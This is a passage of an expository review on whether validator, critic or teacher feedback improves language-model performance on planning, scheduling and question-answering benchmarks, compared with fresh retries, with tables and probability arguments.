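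The two planning domains differ only in their names, so the benefit depended on familiar words. Reliance on recall would explain this. Text about stacked objects often describes someone moving whatever is in the way, so GPT-4 could recall a remedy when told that the red block isn't clear, but not when told that an object lacks "province". GPT-4 may instead have been able to plan a little but lost track of the strange names, leaving its plans too far from correct for one message to help. A modest benefit would also be hard to detect in the disguised domain, where GPT-4 solved only 4% of problems at the first attempt. Either way, the Blocksworld result contradicts the general claim that feedback content hardly matters, but supports the group's wider view that GPT-4 depended on familiar material.

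### The arithmetic of retries

The results show how far a calculated retry score can be from the measured one. If every colouring problem had a 16% chance of being solved on each attempt, 15 attempts would solve

1 − 0.84¹⁵ = 0.93,

or 93% of them. GPT-4 solved 40%. An experimenter who used the calculated figure as the baseline would conclude that feedback had done enormous harm.

The calculation fails because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose GPT-4 has a 40% chance per attempt of solving each of 40 graphs and no chance of solving the other 60. It would then solve 16% on the first attempt and nearly 40% within 15 attempts, which matches the two measured scores. The real distribution is surely less tidy, since GPT-4 solved 44% with 25 retries, so it must have had a small chance per attempt on some graphs.

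Whenever problems differ in difficulty, retries solve fewer of them than the uniform calculation predicts. If pᵢ is the chance of solving problem i on each attempt, the expected share still unsolved after k independent attempts is the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. This function is convex (it curves upwards), so its average is at least as large as its value at the average p, which the uniform calculation uses.

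A possible objection is that GPT-4 may have been less likely to solve a problem on any one attempt at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. The scores for 25 retries allow a check that doesn't use the single-shot score. If all problems were equally hard and 15 attempts left a share u of them unsolved, 25 attempts would leave a share of u to the power 25/15.

| Domain | 15 retries, calculated from the single attempt | 15 retries, measured | 25 retries, calculated from the measured 15 | 25 retries, measured |
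|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 54% | 28% | 42% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 93% | 40% | 57% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | over 99% | 68% | 85% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 46% | 9% | 15% | 14% |

The second calculation is also much too high for graph colouring and Blocksworld, so temperature can't explain the whole gap. It fits the other two domains, but in the Game of 24 it stops fitting as the number of retries grows. The same rule predicts 96% after 150 retries, and the measured figure was 70%.

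Because problems differ in difficulty, two methods can also have the same success rate per attempt and still solve different numbers of problems. In Li and Li's experiment on formal proofs, Qwen succeeded about as often per attempt when it saw its failed proof and the error message as when it started afresh, but with feedback it proved slightly fewer different theorems in four tries. A failed attempt in the prompt can draw the next one towards the same approach, which leaves the average success rate unchanged but wastes tries on problems already solved.

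### Later evidence

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called SOFAI-LM on colouring graphs with 5 to 25 vertices. A small language model, Granite 3.3 8B, proposes a colouring and receives up to 15 rounds of feedback. If it still fails, the system passes the problem to a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

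The study compared two messages that listed the same clashes, a short one that put them all on one line and a long one that gave each clash its own numbered line. The model did better with the long format at every graph size, and leaving the history of failed attempts out of its memory also helped at every size. With both changes, it solved 42% of the solvable 25-vertex graphs. Because the two messages contained the same information, the long format's advantage must come from how easily the model can read it.

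SOFAI-LM did not include fresh retries, which would have repeated the same answer at its temperature of zero. We therefore can't tell how much of its 42% came from feedback and how much from extra attempts. The feedback could also include part of a solution. In a worked example, three mutually connected vertices share a colour, and the backprompt adds a smaller problem containing only those three, with a valid colouring. Here the validator does some of the solving, which Stechly's never did.

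When the reasoning model took over a graph colouring problem, it did best with only the original problem and worse when given the earlier attempts and their feedback. On program repair, it did best with the attempts and feedback. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt helps when the error is local, as in a program with one inserted bug, but hinders when a repair may require changing the whole answer. That would also explain GPT-4's colouring results.

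Small graphs soon became easy for larger reasoning models. In early 2025, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* found that every standard model it tested, including GPT-4o, still had error rates above 60% on some problem sets. A few months later, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave reasoning models 500 graphs with eight vertices, five times each. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, made no errors on prompts about graphs and two on prompts about friends choosing shirts, which left almost nothing for validator feedback to correct.

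The errors that remained resembled those in GPT-4's critiques. All the models that could be checked sometimes invented edges, and then often declared that no valid colouring existed. With the graph wording, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared this 39 times, and in 33 of those cases it would have been right if the invented edges had been real. A loop like Stechly's can't easily correct this kind of error, because the model has proposed no colouring for the validator to check, and showing that the model is wrong would require a valid colouring from another source.

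Language models have also become better at the Game of 24. In *CORE* (2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 61% of 200 problems in one attempt when it could write out its reasoning, and 92% with a search guided by a validator. The problems differed from Stechly's, so the 61% can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 5%.

Studies from 2026 with proper retry controls mostly concern programs, and for small models they agree with the colouring result. Verma found that showing the real test output instead of a bare failure notice changed the score by 0 to 2.6 points, never significantly. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), relevant feedback helped small models repair a program they had been shown, but they solved no more problems than with fresh retries. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of programs with machine-checked proofs, found the same for open models given the same number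 of attempts. The strongest models improved steadily over 15 rounds, but the rising score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback rather than extra attempts.

Feedback clearly helped in some other studies. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), models wrote lists of rules for acting in random grids. Under the same limits, the rules provably covered about 14 points more of the test set with validator feedback than with independent restarts. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), models played TextWorld, a text-based game. At equal computation, messages that listed the commands allowed at the point of failure worked much better than a raw error message, but giving only the location of the error was not enough. The colouring backprompts were similarly limited, because they named the bad edge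 but left GPT-4 to find a colour that fit.

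## Travel plans and schedules checked by several critics

A travel plan can break many kinds of rule, unlike a graph colouring, which can break only one. It may cost too much, leave out a meal or book a room that doesn't accept such a short stay. The position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed checking such plans with separate programs called critics. In 2024 tests on travel plans and schedules, this design raised every model's scores, but none of the tests compared it with fresh retries. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with a similar loop. Feedback beat retries on only one of three tasks, and the prompt for that task left out some of the rules.

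### What the critics guarantee

In LLM-Modulo, a language model generates a complete candidate plan, and each critic checks it for one kind of constraint. Hard critics check correctness, such as cost or timing, and must be sound. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the critics' messages into one backprompt. It can pass on every message, choose one at a time, or request a different sort of plan. Some critics may also suggest part of a plan, which makes them partly solvers. People help write the critics and complete the problem statement, but they stay out of the loop to avoid the Clever Hans effect, in which a person unintentionally steers the model to the right answer.

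Suppose there are m critics, and critic i accepts only plans that satisfy rule i. The loop returns a plan only when all m critics accept it, so any plan it returns satisfies all m rules, however weak the model is. As with a single validator, whether the loop returns anything still depends on the model. The guarantee doesn't cover rules that have no critic.

In Meeting Planning, a task from Google's Natural Plan benchmark, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible in the time available. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* used only a format check and a critic that tested whether each planned meeting was possible. Neither checked whether more meetings would fit, so a schedule with two meetings would pass even if a third could be added. Lee and colleagues' evaluator also couldn't tell whether a schedule had the most meetings possible, so they let their search continue to its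 limit.

Adding critics also raises the chance of rejecting a correct plan. If each of 13 critics independently rejected 2% of the plans that satisfy its rule, a fully correct plan would pass all 13 only about 77% of the time (0.98¹³).

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional solver, where one exists, can be orders of magnitude more efficient than this loop. They defend LLM-Modulo by arguing that critics are easier to combine than solvers, and that a language model can propose plans for problems that no solver's input language can express.

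### A trip to Myrtle Beach

The first large test used *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests. Its scoring program checks 13 rules. Five are hard constraints that a request may state: the budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and means of transport. The other eight are commonsense constraints. The plan must use only the supplied data, include everything essential, keep each day's activities in that day's city and follow a sensible route. It must not repeat a restaurant or an attraction, or combine incompatible kinds of transport, and it must respect each lodging's minimum stay. The benchmark's instructions omit these eight rules to test whether models apply them unprompted.

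One request is for a three-day trip for one person from Washington to Myrtle Beach, from 13 to 15 March 2022, for at most $1,400. The traveller has no preferences about food, rooms or transport. The prompt listed the available flights, restaurants, attractions and lodgings. GPT-4o mini's plan for the first day included a flight at 9:19, two attractions, lunch at Exotic India, dinner at Twigly and a room listed as "Cozy Brooklyn Room", though it is not in Brooklyn.

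The plan passed the format check, and the remaining critics found two faults. The room did not meet the minimum-nights rule, and the breakfast on day 3 was invalid or not in the data. No critic reported a budget fault, so the plan cost no more than $1,400. The backprompt contained the original prompt, the plan, a list of both faults and a request for a corrected version.

To fix the plan, the model must find a Myrtle Beach room that accepts a two-night stay and a breakfast place that is in the data and not already in the plan. Both are in the prompt. But the new room may cost more and put the plan over budget, much as recolouring one vertex of a graph can create a conflict with a neighbour. The budget critic would then report the new fault in the next round.

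The first message also revealed to the model that the checker enforced minimum stays. The lodging data include these minimums, but the instructions required only that the details "align with commonsense".

### The first test with all the critics

In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) turned the benchmark's scoring rules into critics and ran the loop on its 180 validation requests, with up to 10 rounds for each. GPT-4 Turbo produced a fully valid plan for 8 requests (4.4%) with one attempt and 37 (20.6%) with the loop. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 0% to 5%.

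Single-attempt scores are so low partly because a plan must satisfy every rule at once. GPT-4 Turbo's first plans passed 84.9% of the individual commonsense checks, but only 25.6% of the plans passed all eight. That is close to the 27% (0.849⁸) expected if the checks were independent. In the feedback loop, the pass rate for individual checks rose to 89.2% and the share of plans that passed all eight rose to 40.6%, again close to the expected 40% (0.892⁸). A modest improvement on each rule can therefore produce a large gain in the final score.

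Gundawar and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, score 100%. But Xie and colleagues accepted a person's plan into the dataset only if it met every constraint in the scoring program, so the 100% was guaranteed and doesn't measure how often people succeed at the first attempt.

The study also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with some of the critics removed. The final pass rate was 2.8% with only the commonsense critics, 1.6% with only the hard-constraint critics and 1.1% with only the format critic. Only five, three and two requests passed, compared with nine for the full set, which is too few to show which critics matter most. Removing a critic also changes when the loop stops. Without a budget critic, the loop can accept a plan that is too expensive, even if the model could have fixed it.

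Across all rounds, the critics for cost, lodging and missing or invalid information flagged errors most often. GPT-4 Turbo could also write code for the critics, which matched the existing critics after small corrections, mostly to syntax and function calls. Such code offers the same guarantee only once someone has verified that it is correct.

### Four scheduling tasks

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, the follow-up from November 2024, added the three tasks of Natural Plan. In Trip Planning, the model must find an order in which to visit up to ten cities by direct flights, with fixed lengths of stay and events on certain days. In Calendar Scheduling, it must find a time when everyone can meet. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with up to 10 rounds of the loop.

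| Model | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning | Calendar Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 → 15.0 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 36.9 → 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 → 23.9 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 56.1 → 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 → 25.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 | 57.1 → 69.5 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

The gains were much smaller on the hardest problems in some tasks. GPT-4o solved none of the 200 ten-city trips at first and six with the loop, so nearly all of its large gain in Trip Planning came from trips with fewer cities.

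The study didn't test fresh retries, which would have been pointless at its temperature of zero. The closest control was a version of Calendar Scheduling in which the model was told only that its proposed time didn't work and was asked for another. GPT-4o mini did consistently worse with this message than with a full list of clashes. Naming only the first clash worked about as well as listing them all. The details of a clash therefore helped, but the experiment can't show how much better they were than starting over.

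A longer test complicates this result. The researchers ran the loop for 50 rounds and varied how many earlier failed schedules they kept in the prompt. Accuracy rose as they kept more, up to about ten schedules, but adding the critics' messages made no significant difference. Calendar Scheduling may be unusual because there are few possible times. Lee and colleagues left it out of their own tests because a program can solve it by trying every option. With so few options, a list of rejected times narrows the choice even if the model isn't told why each one failed.

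Asking for several schedules at every step helped most. With this method, GPT-4o mini solved 87.4% of the calendar problems within 10 rounds, compared with 61.6% in the ordinary loop. Because the method branches at every step, it can check far more than ten schedules, so at least part of the gain comes from extra guesses.

On TravelPlanner, the researchers also tried removing options that the critics had ruled out. For example, if the model chose a studio with a seven-night minimum for a five-day stay, the next prompt no longer listed that studio. GPT-4o solved 65 of the 180 requests with the filter and 38 without it. The same loop without the filter had solved 43 in the main experiment, so a difference of a few requests means little, but the filter's gain of 27 is much larger. GPT-4o mini gained almost nothing. The filter makes the remaining problem smaller, so part of GPT-4o's improvement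 comes from the validator.

### Fresh retries and unstated rules

Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, on three of these tasks. In one condition, the model made independent attempts until an evaluator accepted one, up to a limit of 800. In another, it wrote ten plans and revised each for up to 80 turns, using the evaluator's messages and its own analysis of them. The costs are averages per problem, at October 2024 prices. The intervals are calculated as if the two scores were independent.

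| Task | Independent attempts | Revision with feedback | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cost of attempts and of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 55.6% | 82.8% | +27 (+18 to +36) | $0.47 and $2.75 |
| Trip Planning | 77.2% | 74.4% | −3 (−9 to +4) | $0.10 and $3.23 |
| Meeting Planning | 69.4% | 62.0% | −7 (−13 to −2) | $0.39 and $2.53 |

In Trip Planning and Meeting Planning, feedback did no better than retries, as in graph colouring, and cost several times more. Lee and colleagues suggest that TravelPlanner differs because of its unstated commonsense rules. For example, a model that receives the messages can learn that a trip should end in the city where it began, which a model that starts afresh each time is never told. If they are right, much of the feedback gain on TravelPlanner comes from supplying information missing from the prompt, as in the situation puzzles,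 and is little evidence that the model can repair a plan. Adding the eight rules to the original prompt and repeating both conditions would test this.

Feedback may still help when the prompt states all the rules, despite the poor results of plain revision. The study's main method, Mind Evolution, keeps a collection of candidate plans, favours those with better scores and has the model combine and revise them. It solved 96.2% of the Trip Planning problems for 17 cents each, well ahead of both other methods. Revising a single plan many times can leave the model stuck with a bad start, which a collection of plans avoids. On TravelPlanner, Mind Evolution solved 76.1% of the problems without the evaluator's messages and 91.1% with them. Both versions used the evaluator's scores to choose plans, so the 15-point difference measures the value of the messages alone, though only on the task with unstated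 rules.

### Reasoning models in the loop

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* tested OpenAI's o1 models, the company's first reasoning models, in the same kind of loop. The problems were long Blocksworld plans, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked places), graph colouring, TravelPlanner and Trip Planning. The journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model O1* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), reports that o1 performed better in the loop than on its own. It also reports that o1 was expensive, with unpredictable costs, and that in a case study other ways of spending the same money worked just as well.

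Lee and colleagues report that one attempt by o1-preview solved 11.7% of the TravelPlanner requests and cost 60 cents, while independent attempts by Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 55.6% for 47 cents. In Trip Planning, o1-preview solved 36.2% for 53 cents and Flash solved 77.2% for 10 cents. However, only Flash had an evaluator to pick out a correct answer.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* tentatively suggests that o1 makes better use of feedback than earlier models. The experiments can't establish this, because they didn't test retries without feedback, and a stronger model also gains more from those. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts solve about 40% of the problems, and with a 20% chance they solve about 89%. We would therefore expect a stronger model to gain a lot in the feedback loop, whether or not it uses the feedback well.

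Newer results have the same ambiguity. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran an LLM-Modulo loop on requests based on the logs of a travel company's planning service. A plan is feasible if it passes a format check, which covers the accuracy of names and times, and then a commonsense check. The scores below are the two published pass rates multiplied together, and the repair rates are derived from those scores.

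| Model | Feasible with one attempt | Feasible with the loop | Implied repair rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 85% | 40% | 25 → 103 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35% | 42% | 11% | 12 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 40% | 19% | 9 → 34 |

GPT-5.4 repaired a larger share of its failures than the two small open models, even though its failures were probably on harder requests. It may make better use of feedback, or it may just have a higher chance of success on each new attempt. Separating these explanations would require fresh retries without feedback. Qwen3-14B repaired a smaller share of its failures than the smaller Qwen3-8B, so the repair rate doesn't simply rise with model size.

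For these small models, the checker was more useful in training than in a loop. After reinforcement learning with the rule-based part of the score as the reward, Qwen3-14B produced feasible plans for 80% of requests in a single attempt, which took about 15 seconds. This was nearly twice its score in the loop and slightly better than a single attempt by GPT-5.4.

### Where these benchmarks stand

Validators no longer have much to correct in some of these tasks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini-3-flash three times on 50 problems from each Natural Plan task. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 93% in Calendar Scheduling, 84% in Meeting Planning and 98% in Trip Planning. Adding a conventional planner and up to four rounds of refinement based on validator reports changed each score by at most half a percentage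 point.

GPT-5.4 did about as well as Gemini in Meeting Planning but solved only 5% of the Trip Planning problems. La Malfa and colleagues attribute low scores on this task to how the answer key counts days. In one benchmark example, the stays in five cities add up to 20 days, but the trip lasts 16. This works only if each of the four flight days counts for both cities, but GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure. A critic that checks the length of each stay would reveal this misunderstanding, and the resulting gain would be weak evidence of better planning. The scores are also imprecise, because a language model compared the answers with the key, and judging the same answers repeatedly changed the results by up to 12 points.

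By early 2025, a better search method, Mind Evolution, had solved all 180 of TravelPlanner's validation requests, using the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro for the few that Flash had failed. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the same requests with GPT-4o and at most eight rounds of refinement, compared with 23.9% for GPT-4o in the 2024 loop. Most of that difference must come from the system around the model, which splits the work into retrieval, planning and a final stage of checks and revisions.

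Sokoban remains harder. On levels with corridors 90 to 100 squares long, La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 34% alone and 40% with their planner and validator, but Gemini-3-flash dropped from 76% to 68% with the same help. *SokoBench* (Monti and colleagues, 2026) also reports only modest improvements when reasoning models could use tools to validate and solve the puzzles.

Newer travel benchmarks also include needs that are hard to write critics for. In *TREK* (2026), the best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. Of its plans, 86.3% were physically possible and 94.9% had no invented details, but only 50.7% met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs.

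## Questions answered with feedback from a model that knows the solution

It is hard to write a program that explains what is wrong with an answer to a bar-exam question or a graduate physics problem. Usually a program can only compare the final answer with a key. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore gave the key, a worked solution or a checklist to a second language model or an automatic judge, which supplied the feedback. This feedback can point out the faulty step and suggest a better approach, which VAL and the colouring checker never did. But it can give away part of the answer or explain the solution wrongly.

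### Ten attempts with an informed critic

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, the model was given the question again with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. In the simplest condition, the feedback was only that the answer was wrong. In the second, the model was given the correct answer and wrote its own feedback. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback.

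| Task | Form of the answer | What the feedback model saw |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Whole number from 0 to 999 | Full solution |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Number or formula | Full solution |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | One of 4 options | Full solution |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | One of 4 options | Answer only |
| MMLU Pro (a harder version) | One of up to 10 options | Answer only |
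| TriviaQA and PopQA (facts) | Name or short phrase | Answer only |
| Five-digit multiplication, ordinary and in base 16 | Number | Full solution |

To limit leakage, a filter replaced the correct answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in the feedback. For multiplication, it also hid the partial products, since adding them would give the answer. This kind of filter doesn't catch hints that rule out every other answer.

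The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

Scores rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared them with a ceiling, the score an ideal model would get if it used all the feedback it received. The ceiling is below 100% where the feedback was poor. On AIME, Claude with extended thinking started at about 50% and the other models at 20 to 35%, but even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below their ceilings, or about five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA the gap was 3 to 8 points. Both versions of Claude came close to a perfect score on ordinary multiplication, but no model scored above 20% on base-16 multiplication.

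All three models solved more AIME problems with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini than when told only that their answer was wrong. Maverick's score rose from 46.7% to 73.3%, Scout's rose by 33.3 points, and Llama 3.3's by 26.7. Each gain is only eight to ten problems.

The study had no fresh retries, but one of its side experiments gives an upper limit on what they could have achieved. Llama 3.3 answered each question 100 times, and the researchers grouped the questions by how often it was right. The next table covers the hardest group, the questions it got right at most 10% of the time.

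| Task | Questions in the group | Right at first attempt | Right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58 | 3.4% | 81.0% |
| TriviaQA | 122 | 4.1% | 75.4% |
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 | 5.0% | 73.1% |
| MMLU Pro | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% |

If each attempt has at most a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts succeed at most 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time. All four final scores are above 65%, though the margin for MMLU Pro could be random variation. Real retries would probably have scored well below 65%. If the average chance is about 4%, as the first attempts on TriviaQA suggest, ten attempts would solve no more than about a third of the questions.

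The feedback gain was large, but it is less clear what the solver contributed to it. A trivia question mainly tests whether the model knows a fact, and a hint from a critic that has the answer can supply the missing knowledge.

### Solving by elimination

On a multiple-choice question there is a cheaper way to use feedback. With n options, a solver that never repeats a rejected one must reach the right answer after at most n − 1 rejections. Suppose it is right at first with probability a and otherwise picks at random among the options still open. Its accuracy within k attempts, for k up to n, is then

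a + (1 − a)(k − 1)/(n − 1).

For a solver that starts at 50%, this gives the following scores, with no improvement at all in its understanding.

| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (GPQA, MMLU) | 50% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 (MMLU Pro) | 50% | 56% | 67% | 100% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model could therefore get a perfect score on all three multiple-choice sets within ten attempts by eliminating options. Jiang and colleagues considered this objection and found that the models tended to stay with one or two choices, even after several rounds of feedback that these were wrong, rather than eliminating options systematically.

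This habit keeps the inflation below its maximum but doesn't remove it. A model that starts at 60% on four-option questions, repeats its first choice on half of its failures and eliminates options on the other half will still reach 80%. Maverick scored 85.9% on GPQA when told only that its answers were wrong, so that score is weak evidence that it could correct an argument. Feedback from GPT-4.1 mini raised the score to 96.5%, and this further gain of 10.6 points is better evidence because elimination was possible in both conditions. The AIME gains are stronger evidence still, since ruling out nine of 1,000 possible answers hardly helps.

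Elimination also affects how to interpret the failures. A model that has been told A, B and C are wrong can choose D without knowing any chemistry. If it gives ten wrong answers to a four-option question, at least seven are repeats. Such a failure shows that the model didn't act on the rejections, but not whether the science was too hard for it.

### Why some errors survived ten rounds

OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved on four of the tasks by cause of failure. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude didn't follow clear and accurate feedback. Two people checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 96% of them.

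Poor feedback accounted for 25 to 31% of the failures on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, compared with 0 to 14% on AIME and GPQA. This may be because the feedback model saw only the final answer for TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, but a full solution for AIME and GPQA. A model that knows the answer can still explain it incorrectly. In an MMLU question about a homeowner who had missed two insurance payments before a fire, GPT-4.1 mini argued that the insurer's duty to pay depended on those payments. According to o4-mini, the correct option was based on the opposite view.

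The label "resistance" also covers different kinds of failure. In one problem, the model must find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Scout assumed that the region was a smaller rectangle with sides half as long and answered 1/4. The feedback correctly explained that the boundaries are generally slanted lines. Scout said that it had changed its understanding and repeated the point about the boundaries, but then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again. The right answer is 1/2, because each slanted line cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half. Scout may have accepted the correction but been unable to do the geometry that followed from it. Across all models and tasks, the model said it understood the feedback in over 95% of replies, so such statements don't help predict what it will do next.

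In another published example of resistance, Scout had to say which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. It chose wheat, citing the breeder Norman Borlaug. This didn't match the answer key, and GPT-4.1 mini told Scout to look for the cereal that breeders had targeted first. Scout chose wheat again. Most histories do start the Green Revolution with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the key looks doubtful.

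The researchers tested several explanations for the remaining errors. Familiarity, measured by Wikipedia page views, had no consistent effect. Longer calculations didn't reduce the improvement either, as Scout gained more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The models also didn't share a large set of questions that none could answer. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed only two.

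Confidence was the best predictor. To measure it, the researchers sampled 50 answers after a feedback message, grouped those with the same final answer and calculated the semantic entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the estimated probability of group i. H is zero if all the answers agree and 0.69 if two are equally likely. The repair rate rose from near zero at low entropy to between 0.4 and 0.8 at high entropy. Jiang and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that confident answers resist correction, although in an earlier abstract they had ruled out overconfidence as a cause. A different measure, based on the probability of each token in the first answer, predicted improvement poorly.

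The entropy result has a simpler possible explanation. A model whose answers vary is more likely to find the right one within ten attempts, whatever feedback it gets. Entropy should therefore also predict success with fresh retries, and only a comparison with those retries could show that uncertain models are more receptive to feedback.

Changing how answers were sampled helped in part. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but barely improved the scores. The researchers then had the model write 25 answers per round, discarded any final answer it had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. Scores rose clearly on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, the surrounding software is eliminating rejected options, and the procedure fails only if all 25 samples repeat them.

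### Checklists for essays and proofs

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to long written answers. The final version has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including California bar-exam essays, humanities essays from Korean university entrance papers and mathematics problems. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions. Language models drafted most of these questions from a reference answer, and the researchers then revised them. Experts judged 96.1% of 854 sampled checklist items appropriate. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item. GPT-4.1 does the marking, so the validator can wrongly pass or fail an answer.

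A model has five turns. In unguided refinement, it is asked to improve its answer without being told what is wrong. In guided refinement, it receives the checklist items it failed. These are some of the results for 34 models from 2024 and 2025, with repair rates calculated from the pass rates.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided | Implied repair rate, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
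| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5% | 8.6% | 88.1% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% | 29% |

The models' scores barely changed without guidance, as in most of the self-critique experiments with GPT-4. When the models did get guidance, most of the gain came immediately, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 81.7% on the second turn. Lee, Kim and colleagues write that most open models with at least 70 billion parameters ended above 90%, but in their results only DeepSeek-R1 did, and Llama 3.1 405B ended at 64.9%.

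In a further experiment, two models received the whole checklist from the second turn on, without being told which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by the fifth turn, compared with 31.3% in unguided refinement and 94.7% in guided refinement. About 45 points of the 63-point difference between unguided and guided refinement therefore came from seeing the checklist, and only 19 from learning which items were still missing. The proportions were similar for Llama 3.1 70B.

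Much of the benefit therefore resembles the gain on TravelPlanner, where feedback revealed unstated rules. A checklist item can also contain part of the solution. If an item asked whether an essay discusses a particular legal exception, a student who had never thought of the exception would know to include it. Because the feedback and the marking scheme use the same items, a model could sometimes pass by addressing an item in a sentence or two, without improving the argument.

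### Training a model to use feedback

If using feedback is a skill of its own, training should improve it. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook et al., 2026) tests this with a method called RL²F (Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback). A student model answers a problem, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model writes a hint and the student tries again. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it also sees the reference solution or the results of hidden software tests. The student earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 if it runs out of turns, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded conversations more likely.

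The small model Gemma 3 12B improved about as much on first answers with RL²F as with ordinary single-turn training. On later turns, the RL²F version did better by a growing margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained only on mathematics, nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard set of applied mathematics problems. Flash also got better at using a teacher's hints in other fields.

| Task with a teacher | Gemini 2.5 Flash | After single-turn training | After RL²F |
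|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The researchers also tested ten multi-turn tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle, poker and finding a way through a maze, and found that the gains transferred to some tasks but far from all. RL²F raised the average score by almost 5 points, and the trained model beat both alternatives on seven tasks. Most of the increase came from three tasks: a word-grouping puzzle (+19 points), the maze (+12.5) and decoding circuits (+8.5), where single-turn training did even better. Scores on the remaining seven tasks rose by about one point on average, and code editing got worse.

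Klissarov and colleagues checked for leaks in the evaluations by searching the teacher's messages for the answer and having a language model judge whether the messages revealed it. The two checks flagged an average of 0.3% of cases. Even if each message had a 0.3% chance of leaking the answer, the chance of at least one leak in ten messages would be about 3%, too small to explain the gain on Linguini.

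Partial leaks are harder to count. In one transcript, the student had found two formulas, each valid on one side of an interval, and needed a single formula for the whole interval. According to the student's reasoning, the teacher's hint was to combine the two with weights based on the error function, which gives a smooth step between them. The correct answer is exactly this combination, so the teacher had supplied the main idea and left the final algebra to the student. Partial leaks could also widen the gap between models, because a student with more practice at using hints gets more out of them.

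### What a low score means

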